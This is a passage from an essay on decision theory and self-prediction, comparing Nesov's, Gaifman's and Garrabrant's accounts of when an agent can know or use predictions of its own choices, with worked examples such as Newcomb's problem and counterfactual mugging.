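Nesov's rule raises a similar difficulty when he extends it to other parts of the world. In Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can simulate its predictor and so treats the forecast as settled. Nesov suggests that if the agent derives early in its search that the predictor expects it to take one box, it should take both.

This works only with a predictor that forecasts one box after proving that the agent will take one box. The rule then keeps the agent from deriving either the forecast or its own act early on. The agent may still prove "if I take one box, the predictor expects one box". Nesov left open the problem of proving that the agent would then take one box and that the predictor would expect it to.

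In the discussion of the post, Wei Dai asked how an agent should know which parts of the world to make unpredictable in this way, and thought the problem might be fatal to the approach. Nesov replied that he wasn't proposing a complete decision method. He suggested that an agent might make all sorts of facts unpredictable, as long as it could still predict them given each of its possible acts. This might even be what controlling a fact means, in which case an agent would want to do it for as many facts as possible.

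The suggestion can't apply to every fact, because it protects the agent only if the agent can make the prediction false. If an agent proves that it will rain tomorrow and leaves its umbrella at home to defy the proof, it will still rain. To use the rule, an agent has to know which facts its act could contradict, which is much of what Wei Dai was asking.

Gaifman faces a similar question about which events count as given-world events. He usually relies on causes, so anything that happened before the choice counts as given. In Newcomb's problem, this would make the contents of the opaque box independent of the choice, and the agent should take both boxes. But he imagines someone who has seen, over many rounds, that people who take one box nearly always find it full. He concludes that she can't honestly say her choice has no bearing on what she will find. The contents are then not a given-world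 event, even though they were set before she chose, and she may take one box because the million is likely to be there if she does.

A causal decision theorist can accept the acyclicity principle and still take both boxes, because they would classify the boxes' contents differently. An agent can apply the principle only after deciding what its choice bears on, and people disagree about that in Newcomb's problem.

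## Defining knowledge by what an agent can do with it

Gaifman and Nesov both start with a belief that an agent already has and restrict how the agent may use it to choose. In *Knowledge is Freedom* (2018), Scott Garrabrant instead defines knowing a fact as being free to act on it in any way, so a belief that an agent can't use this freely isn't knowledge in his sense.

The definition is about policies, which assign an act to every situation the agent might be in. Suppose someone can press a red button or a green one, and the sky outside is either blue or grey. There are four policies:

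| Policy | If the sky is blue | If the sky is grey |
|---|---|---|
| Always red | Red | Red |
| Always green | Green | Green |
| Red for blue | Red | Green |
| Green for blue | Green | Red |

A person in a windowless room can follow the policy "always red" or "always green", but not the two policies that make their choice depend on the sky. With a window, they can follow any of the four.

Under Garrabrant's definition, an agent knows a fact if, for any policies it could follow, it could also follow the policy that picks among them according to that fact. For example, picking "always red" when the sky is blue and "always green" when it is grey gives the policy "red if blue, green if grey". The person in the windowless room can't follow that policy, so they don't know the colour of the sky. The person with the window does know it, because any such combination of their four policies is itself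 one of the four.

In symbols, let P be the set of policies the agent could follow, and let φ(e) be the value of the fact in environment e, such as "blue". Let c pick a policy from P for each value. The combined policy is

p(e) = c(φ(e))(e)

and the agent knows the fact if this policy is in P for every possible c.

An agent can respond to a fact without knowing it in this sense. For example, a machine with a light sensor might have three settings: always output red, always output green, or output red when the sky is blue and green otherwise. Its owner can't set it to output green when the sky is blue and red otherwise. The machine's behaviour can depend on the sky's colour, but in only one of the two possible ways, so it doesn't know the colour.

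A reader of the post asked why anyone would define knowledge in terms of choice. Garrabrant replied with the example of someone who can do magic if and only if they believe they can. Either belief would make itself true, so evidence can't settle which one to hold, but the person would do better to believe they can do magic. He therefore thinks a theory of choice has to come before a theory of belief, or at least together with it. The reader objected that a world that responds directly to an agent's beliefs isn't a fair test of a decision theory.

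### Ignoring what one knows

Under this definition, an agent can ignore any fact it knows by picking the same policy for every value of that fact, which amounts to following that policy throughout. For example, the person with the window can still press red whatever the weather.

Suppose a red button pays $10 when the sky is blue, a green button pays $10 when it is grey, and the wrong button pays nothing. If the sky is blue 70% of the time, the best policy for an agent without a window is to always press red, which is worth $7 on average. With a window, the best policy is to press red when the sky is blue and green when it is grey, which is worth $10. The window adds policies without removing any, so the best policy can't be worse than before. An agent therefore can't expect to lose from free information, which is the conclusion of Good's theorem.

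The argument applies to an agent that chooses a whole policy in advance, so it doesn't cover one that simulates its Newcomb predictor, waits for the forecast, and then does whatever looks best. Like Good's theorem, it also assumes that nobody reacts to what the agent is able to know.

### The policy an agent can't follow

If the agent is part of the environment, a full description of the environment includes what the agent does. "Which bill I take" is then a fact about the environment, like the colour of the sky. Garrabrant shows that an agent with a real choice can't know this fact.

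Suppose an agent could follow the policy "always take the $5" and also the policy "always take the $10". If it knew its own act, it could combine the two into "take the $10 where I take the $5, and take the $5 where I take the $10". But it can't follow this policy:

1. If it takes the $5 in some environment, the policy requires it to take the $10 there.
2. If it takes the $10, the policy requires it to take the $5.
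3. It has to take one bill or the other, so it breaks the policy in every environment.
4. It could therefore follow the two original policies but not this combination of them, so it doesn't know which bill it takes.

The proof also works with more than two acts, using the policy "do b where I do a, and a where I do anything else".

This policy requires an agent to do the opposite of what it does, which is a contradiction like that of the liar sentence. The agent can't escape the contradiction by thinking faster or keeping its plans secret. Scriven's contrary chooser, by contrast, can exist, because it only makes other people's predictions false.

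The proof still allows an agent to believe, or even prove, that it will take the $5. Garrabrant says in the discussion that this was part of his motive. People tend to think that if you know what you will do, you have already decided. Programs that prove their own acts before choosing seem to be counterexamples. On his definition, they don't know what they have proved, because they can't act on it freely. An agent that does know which bill it takes can't have had both "always take the $5" and "always take the $10" open to it. Levi similarly holds that an act stops being an option once the agent is certain it won't do it.

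A later list of open problems, *Category-theory-first approaches*, applies a similar idea to the agent that simulates its predictor. It suggests that the case makes sense only if the full proof is not a true input for the agent.

Garrabrant's definition of knowledge supports both sides of the dispute over self-prediction. Under this definition, an agent can ignore any useless fact it knows, and it can't know what it will choose while it still has a choice. But this is partly a matter of words, since the program that proves it will take the $5 still ends up $5 worse off. On this view, the program's mistake is to treat something it controls as settled, but a designer still has to find a way to prevent that.

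### Partial knowledge of one's own act

Garrabrant lists several ways an agent can know part of a fact. One is to know a coarser fact, such as whether a number is odd or even, without knowing the number. Similarly, an agent choosing between the two bills can know that it will take one of them, as Levi pointed out, and that it will be at least $5 richer. Both facts hold whichever bill it takes.

An agent can also know part of its act because it has already decided that part. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) treats an agent that has made a commitment as a subagent with fewer options. Suppose an agent has committed to taking the $10 bill but could use either hand. It knows which bill it will take, but by the same proof as before, it doesn't know which hand it will use.

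Another kind of partial knowledge comes from a proxy that nearly always agrees with the fact in question. The person in the windowless room might have a weather app that is right 95% of the time. They can make their choice of button depend on what the app shows, and so usually on the weather.

A prediction of one's own act is a less dependable proxy. Suppose an agent finds a note predicting which bill it will take. The agent can respond to the note however it likes, so by this definition it knows what the note predicts. But if its policy is to do the opposite, the note is always wrong. The note's accuracy therefore depends on the agent's policy, unlike the weather app's, which stays at 95% however the person responds. The agent can have full knowledge of the note only if the note might be wrong.

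Finally, an agent may learn a fact between two acts. It can combine policies according to that fact only if they agree on the first act, because it must perform that act before learning the fact. An agent that takes one bill today and another tomorrow will know tomorrow what it took today, and can respond freely. It can't know today what it will take tomorrow if its policies cover both days, since the contrary policy for tomorrow's choice is just as impossible.

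Yet Professor Procrastinate does seem to know that he won't write his review. To fit him into the definition, we have to treat his later self as part of the environment. Similarly, Gaifman says that a person who regards part of what they do as caused treats it as an external event. His example is Oedipus, who treated the prophecy about him as an outside force and tried to outwit it. Gaifman thinks this was rational, but that Oedipus would have stopped being an agent if he had merely watched himself marry his mother.

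Treating the later self as external isn't always enough. Suppose Patty, who is giving up smoking, will relapse if and only if she keeps her pack of cigarettes. She can't follow the policy "throw the pack away if I'm going to relapse, and keep it if I'm not", because if she keeps it, she will relapse and should have thrown it away, and if she throws it away, she won't relapse and should have kept it. So she doesn't know whether she will relapse, although she can know that she will if she keeps the pack.

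### When it is safe to assume a fact

Garrabrant later gave a related definition in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), which develops a mathematical theory of time and independence. An agent "observes" a fact, in this sense, if it can safely assume that the fact holds. This requires two conditions:

1. The agent's choice doesn't affect whether the fact holds.
2. If the fact doesn't hold, the agent's choice makes no difference to anything it cares about.

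Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem fails the first condition. The agent can see whether the large box is full before choosing, but the predictor decided whether to fill it based on what it expected the agent to do. The agent therefore can't safely assume that the box is full, even when it sees the money inside.

In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. A disposition to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, and a disposition to refuse is worth nothing, even though an agent that sees tails seems to have no reason to pay. The first condition holds because the agent doesn't affect the coin, but the second fails because what the agent would do on tails affects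 what it gets on heads.

The fact "I take the $5" fails the first condition, so we can exclude it without the contrary policy. The program that takes the $5 assumes this fact and works out what follows about the $10, which the condition forbids. A causal decision theorist, though, would say that an agent in the transparent Newcomb problem doesn't affect what is in the box. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* allows that independence may be something an agent assumes in order to decide, and not only a property of the world. As with Gaifman's given-world events, the agent then has to judge what depends on its choice before it can apply the test.

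### What "could" means

Both definitions depend on what an agent could do, and Garrabrant admits in *Knowledge is Freedom* that he is confused about the word "could". Jeffrey's standard definition of an act, which Garrabrant and colleagues quote, has the same problem, since it refers to what is in the agent's power to make true "if he pleases". *Cartesian Frames* assumes the agent is free to choose and doesn't try to explain that freedom. That assumption is harder to accept for an agent that is part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such an agent only ever takes one action, so it isn't clear what choosing a better one would mean.

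Garrabrant suggests that what an agent could do may be connected to its uncertainty about what it will do. A reader of the post proposed that an agent could do whatever its proof system hasn't ruled out. This would fit Garrabrant's theorem, because an agent that could do several things wouldn't know which one it would do. But it reverses the conclusion about the program that proves it will take the $5. Once the program has ruled out the $10, it could take only the $5, so it counts as knowing its own act and everything else.

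An agent with only one act has only one policy, and combining that policy with itself gives nothing new, so the agent satisfies the definition for every fact, including the colour of a sky it has never seen. Garrabrant finds this odd. The reader who had questioned the definition suggested that the agent should also have to be able to *demonstrate* its knowledge. For any two values of the fact, it would need a policy that could lead to different acts depending on which value held. An agent with one act would fail this test for the colour of the sky. The later definition doesn't solve the problem, because an agent with no choice can't affect anything and so meets both conditions for every fact.

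An agent can also lose knowledge by gaining options. Suppose someone has hidden a number from 1 to 4, and an agent has to press a red or green button. If the agent can learn only whether the number is odd, it has four policies and knows whether the number is odd. If it can instead choose to learn either whether the number is odd or whether it is above 2, but not both, it gains two policies: pressing red only for numbers above 2, and pressing green only for those numbers. But it can't combine policies of the two kinds, for example by pressing green only if the number is 1. So by the definition it no longer knows whether the number is odd, although it can still do everything it could before.

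Giving up an option can have the same effect. If the person with the window promises never to follow "green for blue", they lose one of the four combinations and no longer count as knowing the colour of the sky, even though they can still see it. These cases suggest that Garrabrant's definition measures freedom to respond more than knowledge, and he says that he doesn't yet know how to connect it with probability and proof. That freedom is still useful to measure for self-prediction, because the trouble starts when an agent relies on something it can't respond to freely.

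### Four tests compared

The table applies four tests for harmless information to six cases. For Good's theorem, "Yes" means the theorem guarantees that the agent can't expect to lose by learning the information. For acyclicity and the rule allowing only conditional predictions, it means the agent is allowed to use the information. For the last test, it means the agent can know the information in Garrabrant's 2018 sense.

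| What the agent learns | Good's theorem | Acyclicity | Conditional predictions only | Garrabrant's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proof that I take the $5 | No | No | No | No, if I could take either bill |
| My fast friend says I'll choose A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, as the answer to a sum |
| Cassandra predicts that I'll lend the money | Yes, if only causes matter | No | No | Only that she predicted it |
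| I crave a cigarette | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if I could act against the craving |
| I will lapse next year | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Only if my present act doesn't affect it |
| If I cooperate, my copy does | No | Yes, if the reason is our shared code | Yes | Yes |

All four tests exclude the proof, although the last does so only if "could" means something other than "hasn't been ruled out by proof". Pruss (2026) gives a condition for extending Good's theorem that shows why the proof can't help. Suppose someone can win $1 by betting on a coin that has already landed. A bet on heads is worth 50 cents if they haven't looked, and nearly $1 if they have, because they would then bet on heads only after seeing heads. Pruss therefore requires the bet to be worth the same with and without looking only *given* how the coin landed. To apply this condition to the proof, we would need to know what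 taking the $10 is worth given that the agent takes the $5, but there is no case in which the agent takes both.

The tests disagree about the fast friend because she states the result of a calculation as a prediction. Her result doesn't depend on what the man does, and he could respond to it in any way, so it passes Good's test and Garrabrant's. Gaifman accepts it because the man has already decided to follow the calculation. A rule that allows only conditional predictions excludes the words "you'll choose A". The rule is too strict here, because the man could get around it by asking her which option is worth more.

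Cassandra made her prediction before Eve chose, so Eve can know about it and respond as she likes. While she could still refuse, though, she can't know that the event it predicts will happen. Gaifman allows that Eve may find it strange that Cassandra told her something she can't use, and may think less of Cassandra for it. But Eve can't use the prediction as a forecast of her choice, even if Good's theorem covers it.

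Whether Good's theorem covers this case depends on what counts as a connection between the signal and the act. Skyrms argued that Good's proof works if the states are hypotheses about what the agent's acts would cause. On that reading, Cassandra's earlier prediction is not a problem. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls his argument "hand-wavy" and suggests that it is fallacious, so the "yes" in the table is uncertain.

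The craving passes every test, but it passes Garrabrant's only if the smoker can act against it. Suppose an addict can't help smoking whenever she has a craving, but can choose whether to smoke when she doesn't. She can't follow the policy "smoke only when I don't have a craving", so by Garrabrant's definition she may not count as knowing that she has one. This is hard to believe, since she may feel it more strongly than anyone. The other tests handle her case better because they don't require that she can use the fact in every way.

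Acyclicity and the conditional rule restrict only predictions of the present choice, so they allow any forecast of next year's lapse. Under Garrabrant's stricter definition, Patty can't know whether she will relapse if that depends on whether she keeps the pack. This seems right, because an unconditional forecast of relapse could hide the fact that she can still prevent it. Good's theorem can cover a forecast like the professor's, if the forecast is about what he would do after accepting and doesn't depend on whether he accepts. The theorem doesn't cover the film-goer with the coupon, whose later choices follow different preferences.

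Information can fail Good's test and still be useful, as when an agent learns about a copy of itself. Good's theorem assumes that nobody reacts to what the agent learns, but a copy with the same input learns the same things and reacts to them. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that learning about the copy is harmless. Yet this information can lead both to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and Gaifman's principle allows the agent to use it if it is based on their shared code.

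Under Garrabrant's definition, the agent can know that the other player is its copy, because it could cooperate with copies and defect against everyone else, or do the reverse. But it can't know that its copy will cooperate while it could still choose either act. To know that, it would have to be able to defect whenever its copy cooperates, which is impossible because the two always act the same way.
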